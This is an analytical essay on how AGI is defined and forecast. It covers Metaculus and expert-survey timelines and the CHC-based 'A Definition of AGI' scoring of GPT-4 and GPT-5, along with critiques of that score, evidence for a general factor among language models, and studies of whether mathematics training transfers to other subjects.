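Some of the delay in the weak date may simply reflect time passing without a qualifying system. In August 2025, forecasters put a quarter of the probability before 9 January 2026, half before April 2027 and three quarters before June 2030. If the January date passes with no qualifying system and forecasters learn nothing else, they should drop the first quarter and scale up the rest, which makes the old 62.5th percentile the new median. That point falls in November 2028 if the probability is spread evenly between April 2027 and June 2030, or somewhat earlier if it thins out over time, as it probably does. A median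 of August 2028 is therefore about what one would expect from the passage of time alone, and doesn't show that forecasters thought AI had stopped improving.

Forecasters have given few reasons for their predictions. Metaculus lets users list and vote on "key factors", and in October 2025 the leading factor on Anthony's question was a war over Taiwan, with 27 votes. An AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, presumably a joke, came second with 22. None of the leading factors mentioned the SAT or the video game. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one bettor bet against it "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". When that market opened, the Metaculus median was October 2025. One bettor's reason can't explain the whole forecast, but it is consistent with the exam condition no longer being the obstacle.

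Between July and 26 October 2026, the weak date on Metaculus moved almost a year earlier and the strong date almost two years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that period, which may have been one cause, though the medians alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Forecasters now gave a 25% chance that the official date for the weak question would be before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The rules allow this because the official date is when the developers first made the system's capabilities public, even if the ruling comes later. Some forecasters may think an existing system qualifies, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

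Another forecast on the site suggests that people don't always have the conditions in mind. The median time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the "first general AI system". It is odd to expect superintelligence before general AI, unless a system must also build a model Ferrari to count as general AI. However, medians from different groups don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the general AI question.

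The strong conditions may also be too weak. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's author would not be comfortable using the term AGI for the first system to meet those conditions.

### A stricter definition and a later date

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records on earlier forecasts. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a much more demanding kind of AGI. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, and running it may cost at most five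 times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The survey asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

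The survey's 2050 date is more than seventeen years later than September 2032, Metaculus' date for the strong question shortly before the survey. The actual difference is larger, because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance of it by 2050 in those cases, give only about a 40% chance by 2050. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. This is a rough figure, since it combines medians that may belong to different experts. Metaculus forecasters had put only 1.4% of the strong question's probability after 2199.

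The definition must account for some of the gap. Four demonstrations are a much smaller achievement than outperforming strong professionals in every desk job at a limited cost. When Metaculus medians from the same day are compared, the strong conditions were four years later than the weak ones in July 2026 and three years later in October. Moving from the strong conditions to the institute's definition could easily add more years than that, although the institute's definition is easier in one respect, because it requires no physical work, while the strong conditions include assembling the car.

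Part of the gap comes from who is forecasting. The institute also asked its panel when AI would complete software tasks that take human experts eight hours, with an 80% success rate. Experts gave a median of 2030, superforecasters 2028 and members of the public 2037, so the groups differed by up to nine years on the same definition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals.

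The panel may also be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is late even for the institute's definition, though a short record of near-term forecasts is weak evidence about the 2040s.

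The seventeen-year gap therefore combines the effect of the definition with differences between the forecasters, the 2100 condition, and the time a panel might take to agree that AGI exists. To separate these effects, someone would have to ask the same people, at the same time, when they expect each definition to be met.

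## AGI as the abilities of a well-educated adult

Each of the two Metaculus questions combines four demonstrations that its author thought were telling, without a theory of why those four should add up to general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a much longer list, with a structure taken from the psychology of human intelligence. It gives GPT-5 a score of 57%, where an AGI would score 100%.

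### From intelligence tests to an AGI score

"A Definition of AGI" defines an AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth of ability. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, had earlier led the work on MMLU. His 32 co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, whose own proposal required success in three out of five tasks.

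The definition's list of adult abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people many short tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. People who know a lot of words usually know a lot of facts too, so a vocabulary test and a general knowledge quiz fall into one group, while tests of spotting letters quickly fall into another. Psychologists find these groups with a statistical method called factor analysis and treat each group as evidence of an underlying ability.

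CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a face to a name. The middle layer contains about 16 broad abilities, by the count in *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025). The top layer is a single general factor, *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time have followed the theory since the 2000s. Its categories describe differences between people, so they may not suit machines.

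Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities and give each 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure a mind and not its sensors and motors, so their definition requires nothing like the model Ferrari in Metaculus's harder question. They also leave out professional know-how, so a system could be an AGI on this definition without being able to replace anyone at work. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost everything better and more cheaply than people.

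Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI with task descriptions, examples and, for some tasks, existing datasets, rather than with a benchmark. Anyone may grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This gives some protection against contamination and saturation, since developers can't train a system on a test that doesn't exist yet. It also makes the definition less operational, because two graders can give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable.

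### The school-level part

General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics cover roughly what schools teach. General knowledge has five parts worth two points each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. For science, social science and history, the named tests are AP exams. A 5 is sufficient for one point, and often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or better. (Physics requires a 5 on two exams, because AP splits the subject.)

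A second subject from the same group earns the second point, and further subjects earn nothing. Science has three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology), social science has five, from psychology to comparative government, and history has four. A system with 5s in chemistry and biology therefore gets full marks for science even if it can't solve a basic physics problem. Full marks in all three groups require six of the twelve subjects.

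Hendrycks and colleagues say they stop at two because they are testing for appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. This fits the reference group, since many well-educated adults have forgotten their physics. But the definition is supposed to capture versatility, and here a system that knows half the subjects gets the same mark as one that knows them all. This probably makes little difference to the leading models, which do well on most school exams, but it would matter for a system built to pass the test with as little effort as possible.

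The AP grades are also not strictly necessary for full marks. GPT-4 received full marks for science, although OpenAI had reported that it scored a 5 in biology and only a 4 in chemistry. Either the graders counted physics, or they relied on something other than the chemistry grade.

For writing, a system gets all three points if it scores at least 4 out of 6 on GRE essays. GPT-4 scored 4 in 2023, which was about average for applicants to graduate school. A roughly average essay score is therefore enough for full marks, whereas chemistry requires a top grade. In mathematics, a score above 95% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, earns both arithmetic points. In one problem, Janet has 32 pens and buys six bags of nine and two bags of six, and the system must find her new total. Full marks in the other areas of mathematics require much more, including competition problems in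 algebra and geometry, and multivariable calculus.

All these marks are "subject to memorization and robustness checks". A grader should reword the questions or set similar new ones, to see whether the system has learned the subject or only the test. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how many rewordings to try or how far the score may drop, so two graders could disagree about whether the same 5 in chemistry counts.

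### Pass marks for the other seven abilities

The remaining 70 points have little to do with school. A selection of the tests shows how much the standards vary:

| Ability | Test | Standard for full marks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | Raven's Progressive Matrices: complete a pattern of shapes | 90th percentile | 4 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test: work out a hidden rule that changes without warning | fewer than 15 errors | 1 |
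| Working memory | Watch a film of up to three hours and answer basic questions | correct answers | 1 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a set of 10–20 words after 48 hours' worth of other experience | at least 90% recalled, with few false additions | 1 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | SimpleQA: short factual questions, without a search engine | under 5% made-up answers | 4 |
| Visual processing | Five visual reasoning benchmarks, including one on reading clocks | above 80% on each | 2 |
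| Auditory processing | Transcribe clean and noisy speech | human-level error rates on both | 4 |
| Speed | Ten simple tasks, such as copying text or moving a mouse pointer | average well-educated adult | 10 |

Some of these points are all or nothing. A system that scores 95% on four of the visual reasoning benchmarks and 75% on reading clocks gets 0 out of 2. A zero therefore means that the system fell below a required score, and it may still have some of the ability.

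### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
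| Total | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

GPT-5 scores 29 of 30 points in general knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and 28 of 70 in the other seven abilities. If the definition included only these three school-level abilities, GPT-5 would be one point short of AGI. The missing point is for culture, which covers current affairs and popular culture and isn't on any exam syllabus.

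GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Eleven of those points came from the school-level abilities, and the other 19 came from reasoning, hearing, vision and working memory. Future models can gain almost no more points from school subjects. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacks, 10 are in memory storage, 7 in speed, and 6 each in working memory, retrieval and vision.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. Newer models would presumably score higher. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it might earn the point for adapting to hidden rules, which GPT-5 missed. The paper relates that point to ARC-AGI-3. But it is only one point, and puzzle results are weak evidence of whether a system can remember events from a week earlier.

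### Remembering without notes

GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage because conversations don't change a language model's parameters. The model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but it carries nothing over to a new conversation. In the tests, graders present a story, a phone number or a set of faces, give the system the equivalent of two days or a week of other experience, and then ask about the material in a new session. They must switch off external tools.

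One can object that this rule guarantees the score of zero. A chatbot that saved notes to a file and read them at the start of each session could easily repeat a phone number two days later. People also rely on notebooks and calendars, and nobody concludes that they have no memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues would call the notes a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is loading everything a system should remember, such as a whole codebase, into a very long context window. They consider this expensive and inefficient, and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Another contortion is attaching a search engine to a model that makes up facts. The search hides both the model's unreliable recall and its lack of any lasting memory of its own experiences.

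If long contexts and notes do fail over weeks, a longer test would reveal the failure, and graders wouldn't need to ban them. Graders could let a system work for a month with whatever memory its developers had built, then question it about the first week. If it answered as well as a person would, it would be hard to say what ability it lacked.

Reynolds proposes settling such cases by gradually removing the support. He imagines two systems that both score 80% on retrieval. The first falls to 45% when its support is limited and 20% when it is gone, while the second falls only to 70% and then 65%. He calls the support a contortion in the first system, which depends on it, and compensation in the second, which keeps most of its score without it. Saved notes would count as a contortion under this test, since the system would remember nothing without them.

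It isn't obvious that a tester should be allowed to remove an AI system's tools. Psychologists don't test memory with the hippocampus removed. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience, although engineers attach that module too. The definition therefore depends heavily on the distinction between a part of the system and a tool it uses, but doesn't specify exactly where to draw the line. It also treats tools inconsistently, because graders may leave search on for questions about current affairs.

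The tool rules don't explain most of GPT-5's shortfall, though. If graders allowed both notes and search, and GPT-5 then earned all 10 points for memory storage and the 4 points for not making up facts, its total would rise from 57 to 71. It would still lack 29 points, most of them in speed, vision and working memory.

### How the combining rule changes the score

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. But their total score is an ordinary average, so a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another. They admit that the total could mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have what they call a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

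Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the total itself. He uses the generalised mean,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage score in ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities, here ten. The exponent $p$ controls how far high scores can make up for low ones. At $p = 1$ the formula is the ordinary average. To calculate it at $p = 0.5$, one takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result. For GPT-5 the ten roots add up to about 70, their average is 7, and the square is 49.

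Lower values of $p$ give low scores more influence. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the product of their scores. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ approaches $-\infty$ it approaches the lowest score.

The first column of figures below uses GPT-5's published scores. The other two show what would happen if it earned one or three of the ten points for memory storage and nothing else changed:

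| Rule | Memory storage 0% | Memory storage 10% | Memory storage 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average ($p = 1$) | 57 | 58 | 60 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 49 | 54 | 57 |
| Geometric mean ($p \to 0$) | 0 | 49 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0 | 37 | 49 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The geometric mean multiplies the ability scores together, so a zero in any ability makes it zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 therefore both get 0, although GPT-5 is clearly more capable. GPT-5 would go from 0 to 49 if it earned one point for memory storage, which a system could do by correctly repeating short texts, such as a phone number and a limerick, after two days.

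This is a strange way to measure progress, partly because the zero isn't exact. A system scores 0 if it misses every pass mark, whether by a little or a lot, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models as "near 0%" on memory storage.

Fourati considers the strictest rules too harsh and the ordinary average too generous, so he averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and calls the result a measure of coherence. Using the earlier scores, he gets 24% for GPT-5, compared with its ordinary average of 58%, and 7% for GPT-4.

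The formulas break down at zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16% instead of 0%. The 16% has no meaning apart from that number, because making the number a thousand times smaller would halve the result to about 8%.

The coherence measure is less sensitive. With exact zeros and the published 57% profile, it comes to about 22%. But the measure is severe when scores are exactly zero, because every value of $p$ from −1 to 0 then contributes nothing. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would get about 36%, compared with an ordinary average of 90%. Some people would consider 36% a fair description of such a capable amnesiac and others would find it absurd, and there is no mathematical way to settle the disagreement.

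Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the puzzles. Harder puzzles would have lowered GPT-5's score without making its abilities any less balanced.

The choice of averaging rule does not change which systems count as AGI under the original definition. No ability can score above 100%, so the ordinary average reaches 100% only if all ten abilities do, and then every other mean is 100% too. The rule does affect how close to AGI a system seems to be, and it can change which systems count if the threshold is below 100%. At a threshold of 90%, the capable amnesiac would count as AGI under the ordinary average but not under the geometric mean.

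### Unequal weights and tests that last

The choice to weight the abilities equally also affects the total. Hendrycks and colleagues defend equal weights as a form of agnosticism. They don't give reasoning extra weight because, although reasoning tests predict people's performance on other mental tests well, the same may not be true for AI systems.

Reynolds replies that equal weights aren't neutral, because they amount to a strong claim that every ability matters equally. A slow system can still learn and reason, given time, but one that retains nothing can't build on what it has done. He would weight each ability by how closely it is related to *g* in people and whether other abilities depend on it. His sample weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and literacy, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval,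 and 6% for speed.

Reynolds's weights raise GPT-5's published score from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4's from 27% to about 30%. They cut memory storage from 10% to 7% and add weight to knowledge, literacy and mathematics, where GPT-5 is nearly perfect. This conflicts with his complaint that equal weighting scores systems without long-term memory too highly. The figures for *g* come from people, whose memories all work to some degree, so they can't show how much having no memory matters.

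Reynolds calls his weights illustrative and wants to replace them with weights based on experiments on AI systems. Researchers would damage or improve one ability at a time and see how much the others changed. That would be a better basis than human data or agnosticism, although the experiments are hard without access to a model's internals. In the meantime, he recommends publishing the score under both sets of weights.

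His other complaint is that Hendrycks and colleagues test each system only once. General intelligence, he argues, includes whatever keeps the abilities together under strain, in the way that reproduction and shared ancestry keep the features of a species together. He proposes three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Profile stability compares the ten scores before and after a disturbance, such as a week's delay, a shorter context window or reworded questions. It is high if the system's strong and weak abilities stay the same.
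- Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that the system still knows after one, three and seven days, in fresh sessions and without tools.
- Error decay is high if the system makes fewer mistakes over several attempts at a task, with minimal feedback and without slipping back.

Reynolds combines the three with a geometric mean, so that a system can't fully make up for poor learning with good self-correction. Profile stability uses the correlation between the two sets of scores, which would still be perfect if every score fell by half, so he also reports how far the average fell.

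Durable learning is the most useful addition because it replaces a pass or fail with a rate of forgetting that graders can compare with a person's. Reynolds suggests that people might retain 85% of some kinds of material after a day and 70% after a week. He is less convincing when he worries that a model's reasoning might score 70% today and collapse in three days because it has retained nothing. A model with fixed parameters doesn't change in three days, so a delay alone shouldn't affect how well it solves new problems. It should affect only what the model learned after training, which durable learning already measures.

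Nobody has yet shown that these measures predict anything. Reynolds makes testable predictions, for example that when two systems have nearly equal totals, the more stable one will do better in real use within six months. His figures for particular systems are invented examples, and he says the thresholds need data from many models.

### Whether most adults would pass

A score of 100% requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Near the end of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues say that this score stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree isn't enough.

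The pass marks are too high for most people. Full marks for spotting patterns require the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, so about nine out of ten people in the comparison population would miss 100% because of that test alone. The remaining tenth would also need top AP grades in six subjects and the ability to do competition mathematics and multivariable calculus.

Even moderate standards exclude many people when each person has to meet all of them. Suppose that 90% of adults could get full marks in each of ten abilities, and that the abilities were unrelated. Only 35% would then get full marks in all ten. The real figure would be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but still below 90%.

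Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring abilities that well-educated people often have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. This is an improvement on the expert score for MMLU, which no single person could be expected to reach. But even if each ability is common, it can be rare for one person to have them all. They report no results for people on the full set of tests, so nobody knows what a typical graduate would score. If a typical graduate scored 75%, GPT-5's 57% would look much closer to human level than it does when compared with 100%.

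A typical graduate would also lose points where GPT-5 loses none, probably in calculus and half-forgotten chemistry, but would easily recognise a colleague's face after a weekend. A high pass mark is defensible if the aim is to ensure that no important ability is missing, but it makes the total hard to interpret as a percentage of an ordinary person's intelligence.

### Whether any list of tasks is privileged

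All sides in these disputes assume that the ten abilities are the right ones. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no list is the right one. On his account, "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. Adding "human-level" doesn't help, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools.

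The basic proof is that if a system does well on one task and badly on another, it will pass a test made up only of the first and fail a test made up only of the second. He also proves that if testers can choose how often each task comes up, the lowest average a system can get equals its score on its worst task. For example, changing the weights on the ten abilities can give GPT-5 any total from 0%, with all the weight on memory storage, to 100%, with all of it on mathematics.

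Majumdar goes further and claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can cost a system its AGI status. His proof doesn't establish this. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks, and a system fails on none. Replacing 5% of the tasks with ones it can't do raises its failure rate to 5%, which is still within the limit. The proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate, and a much smaller change is enough only if the system was already close to failing.

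The more modest result stands, but it is not much of an objection to Hendrycks and colleagues, who name their tasks and so meet most of Majumdar's demand. It also doesn't imply that all lists are equally good. Psychologists developed CHC theory to describe people, long before language models existed, which is a good reason to prefer it to a list that an AI company might draw up after seeing its own results.

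Still, the theory doesn't settle every detail. Hendrycks and colleagues match most of their tests to a narrow ability in CHC theory, but they list no match for avoiding made-up facts, worth 4 points, or for the quality of a synthetic voice, worth 3. They also count memory storage and memory retrieval as two abilities, while Reynolds says CHC theory treats them as parts of a single broad ability. Merging them would leave nine abilities, and GPT-5 would score 4 out of 20 points, or 20%, for long-term memory. With the same answers, its ordinary average would then be 61%, and its geometric mean would be 54% instead of 0.

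## Transfer of reasoning from one subject to another

Even a carefully chosen list of subjects leaves out most of what people can learn to do. A high score on the list is evidence about abilities it doesn't cover only if the system got that score by reasoning in ways that also work beyond those subjects.

Two systems could each score 85% in ten school subjects but work differently. The first consists of ten separate programs, each trained on past papers in a single subject. The second also knows the facts of each subject, but it works out its answers with the same methods everywhere, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking whether two statements conflict. An examiner could not distinguish the systems with any exam in those ten subjects. If the examiner added geology and gave both systems a textbook, the second should do reasonably well, while the first would have no program that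 could handle the questions.

People who define AGI by breadth usually have in mind a system that applies the same reasoning ability to every subject, although their definitions require only good marks in each. The assumption comes from human exams, where a university that admits a student with good marks in five subjects expects her to cope with a sixth, and is usually right. Without this assumption, "general" would mean only that a system does well in the subjects tested.

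Real language models are harder to classify than either imaginary system. A model uses one set of parameters to answer questions in every subject, but it could rely on different parts of that set for each. Researchers have looked for shared reasoning by measuring correlations between test scores, training models on one subject and testing them on others, and giving models tasks designed to be unfamiliar.

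### The g factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed *g*, the general factor at the top of CHC theory, in 1904 to explain why people's marks on quite different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. An invented example with five pupils and three tests shows how psychologists measure the pattern:

| Pupil | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 70 | 60 |
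| Ben | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Chloe | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Dev | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Ella | 40 | 40 | 50 |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Here vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8, vocabulary and shapes at 0.6, and arithmetic and shapes at 0.5. No pupil has the same rank on all three tests, but Ana and Ben are generally strong and Ella is generally weak.

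One number per pupil can therefore replace much of the table. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised marks that captures as much of the variation between pupils as possible, and in this example it captures 76%. If every pair of $K$ tests had the same positive correlation $r$, its share would be

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

Three unrelated tests would give a 33% share of the variance, and three perfectly correlated tests would give 100%. With many tests, the share approaches the average correlation, $r$. This fits the human figures in Ilić and Gignac (2024), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, where the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

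These figures describe differences within a group, so nobody can find *g* by testing one person. They also don't show why scores correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a real mental capacity that makes the scores rise together. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, accepted *g* as a summary but not as a capacity. He argued that each test draws on many small, independent processes, and that scores correlate because different tests use some of the same ones.

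### A general factor among language models

Ilić and Gignac applied this kind of analysis to language models. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. According to Krakauer, the general factor explained about 66% of the variance, more than it does in people.

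Ilić and Gignac used only text benchmarks, several of which were subtests of MMLU. In one of their three tests of "fluid" reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), models had to identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog. A model trained on a large part of the internet has read many such scenes. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor they found was something like intelligence or only achievement, so they called it "artificial general ability".

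Gignac and a co-author had earlier proposed defining AGI as this pattern of correlations rather than as a level of performance. Under that definition, a group of weak models could display general intelligence, but a highly capable system could not do so without other systems to compare it to.

Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the model-benchmark pairs had no score, so his main analysis used the 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks: MMLU, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. The first principal component captured 90% of the variance in these scores.

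A figure like that can easily arise without any shared reasoning. Suppose three companies each build a system out of ten separate programs, one for each subject, and spend $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, split equally between the programs. The best-funded system will probably get the highest marks in all ten subjects and the worst-funded one the lowest. The correlations between subjects will then be close to perfect, even though no reasoning transfers from one subject to another.

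Actual models differ in scale in much the same way. Developers usually train newer models with more computation and data, and they try to improve on every well-known benchmark at once. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, though the gains shrank as models grew. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a gap in that text could lower many models' scores on the same tests.

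Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. For each benchmark he fitted a straight line through the scores by release date, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The average correlation was 0.71 after this correction, and the first component captured 77% of the variance. So the pattern isn't just a result of newer models being better. But models released in the same month can differ widely in size and cost, and his correction doesn't account for those differences. A stronger test would compare models trained with equal amounts of computation.

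The "fall" in his title is a drop in the first component's share, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. He attributes it to developers specialising. But each figure comes from only seven models, and some of the benchmarks were nearing saturation. When scores bunch near the maximum, more of the remaining difference between models is noise, which lowers correlations. A further drop to 64% after September 2024 is based on four models and a smaller set of tests. Krakauer concedes that the data can't confirm a second factor.

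He also concludes that models trade some abilities off against others, because after he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative and the average correlation was −0.24. A simpler explanation is that removing the factor itself made the average negative. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general factor, so removing it roughly subtracts each model's own average from its standardised scores. The remainders must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive may still be informative, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate science and between grade-school mathematics and programming.

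Correlations between subjects are some evidence of shared reasoning, but a group of systems built from separate programs could produce them too. Their absence could have been much stronger evidence against it.

### What mathematics training does to other subjects

Researchers can test for transfer by changing a model's training in one subject and holding everything else fixed. If the model uses the same reasoning across subjects, more training in mathematics should also improve its performance in other subjects that require similar reasoning.

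Researchers mostly use two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned a reward. The reward usually depends only on the final result. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 existing models that scored well in mathematics and found that in most of them the gains had not carried over to other domains. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics alone, using each method. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used mathematics problems from that study on the same model and on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

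The table shows the change in percentage points from each starting model. The 2025 column comes from Huan and colleagues, and the other columns come from the later experiment.

| Test | Qwen, rewards (2025) | Qwen, rewards (2026) | Gemma, rewards (2026) | Qwen, imitation (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 | +48.7 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 | +13.7 |
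| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 | −10.6 |
| Healthcare exams (HEAD-QA) | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 | +16.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 | −44.2 |
| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 | −35.8 |

When trained with rewards, Qwen gained roughly three points in science and programming, and about half a point on the healthcare exams, for every ten it gained in competition mathematics. This pattern is plausible if the model uses the same reasoning ability across subjects, because many science questions involve calculation, while healthcare exams also require facts that algebra practice doesn't teach, such as the symptoms of a disease.

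Gemma's result is hard to reconcile with this account. It barely improved at mathematics, so there was little to transfer, but its score on common sense about time fell by 8.4 points. Changes of two or three points in the table could be noise, especially on AIME, which has only 30 questions a year, but a drop of more than eight is harder to dismiss.

Qwen's losses from imitation were far larger. Its HaluEval score fell to exactly zero, which is unlikely for a model that has only forgotten some facts, since it would still guess some answers correctly. It probably stopped giving answers in a form that the marking program accepted. That would still make it useless to users for the task, but it wouldn't be a loss of reasoning.

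The same problem can make transfer look larger than it is. Huan and colleagues reported that a model's score on ACPBench, a test of planning, rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after mathematics training with rewards. In the later experiment, the same untrained model scored 54.3%, and the score rose to 66.1% after training. The trained models scored about the same, so more than 40 points of the first gain depended on how the researchers tested the untrained model. A base model has had little or no training in answering questions in a set format, and practice on mathematics problems can teach it the format along with the mathematics.

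### Logic puzzles and familiar subjects

Logic puzzles are a fairer test of whether reasoning transfers than questions about medicine or law, because they require little knowledge. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of these experiments, which included such puzzles. The researchers took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They used rewards to train a separate copy of a model on each domain, then tested every copy on all six.

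The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when trained on them directly. The results were similar at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen model, which got better at mathematics after training on science, logic or puzzles, but got better at logic and puzzles mainly through direct practice.

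This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from a shared reasoner, since someone who has become better at deduction through mathematics should find logic puzzles easier. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the model's earlier training, which included a great deal of mathematics, code and science but few logic puzzles. In their view, reward training in almost any domain brings out skills the model already has. They cite work in which mathematics scores rose even when the rewards were random or wrong, so a rise in mathematics scores after training on tables doesn't show that anything about tables carried over.

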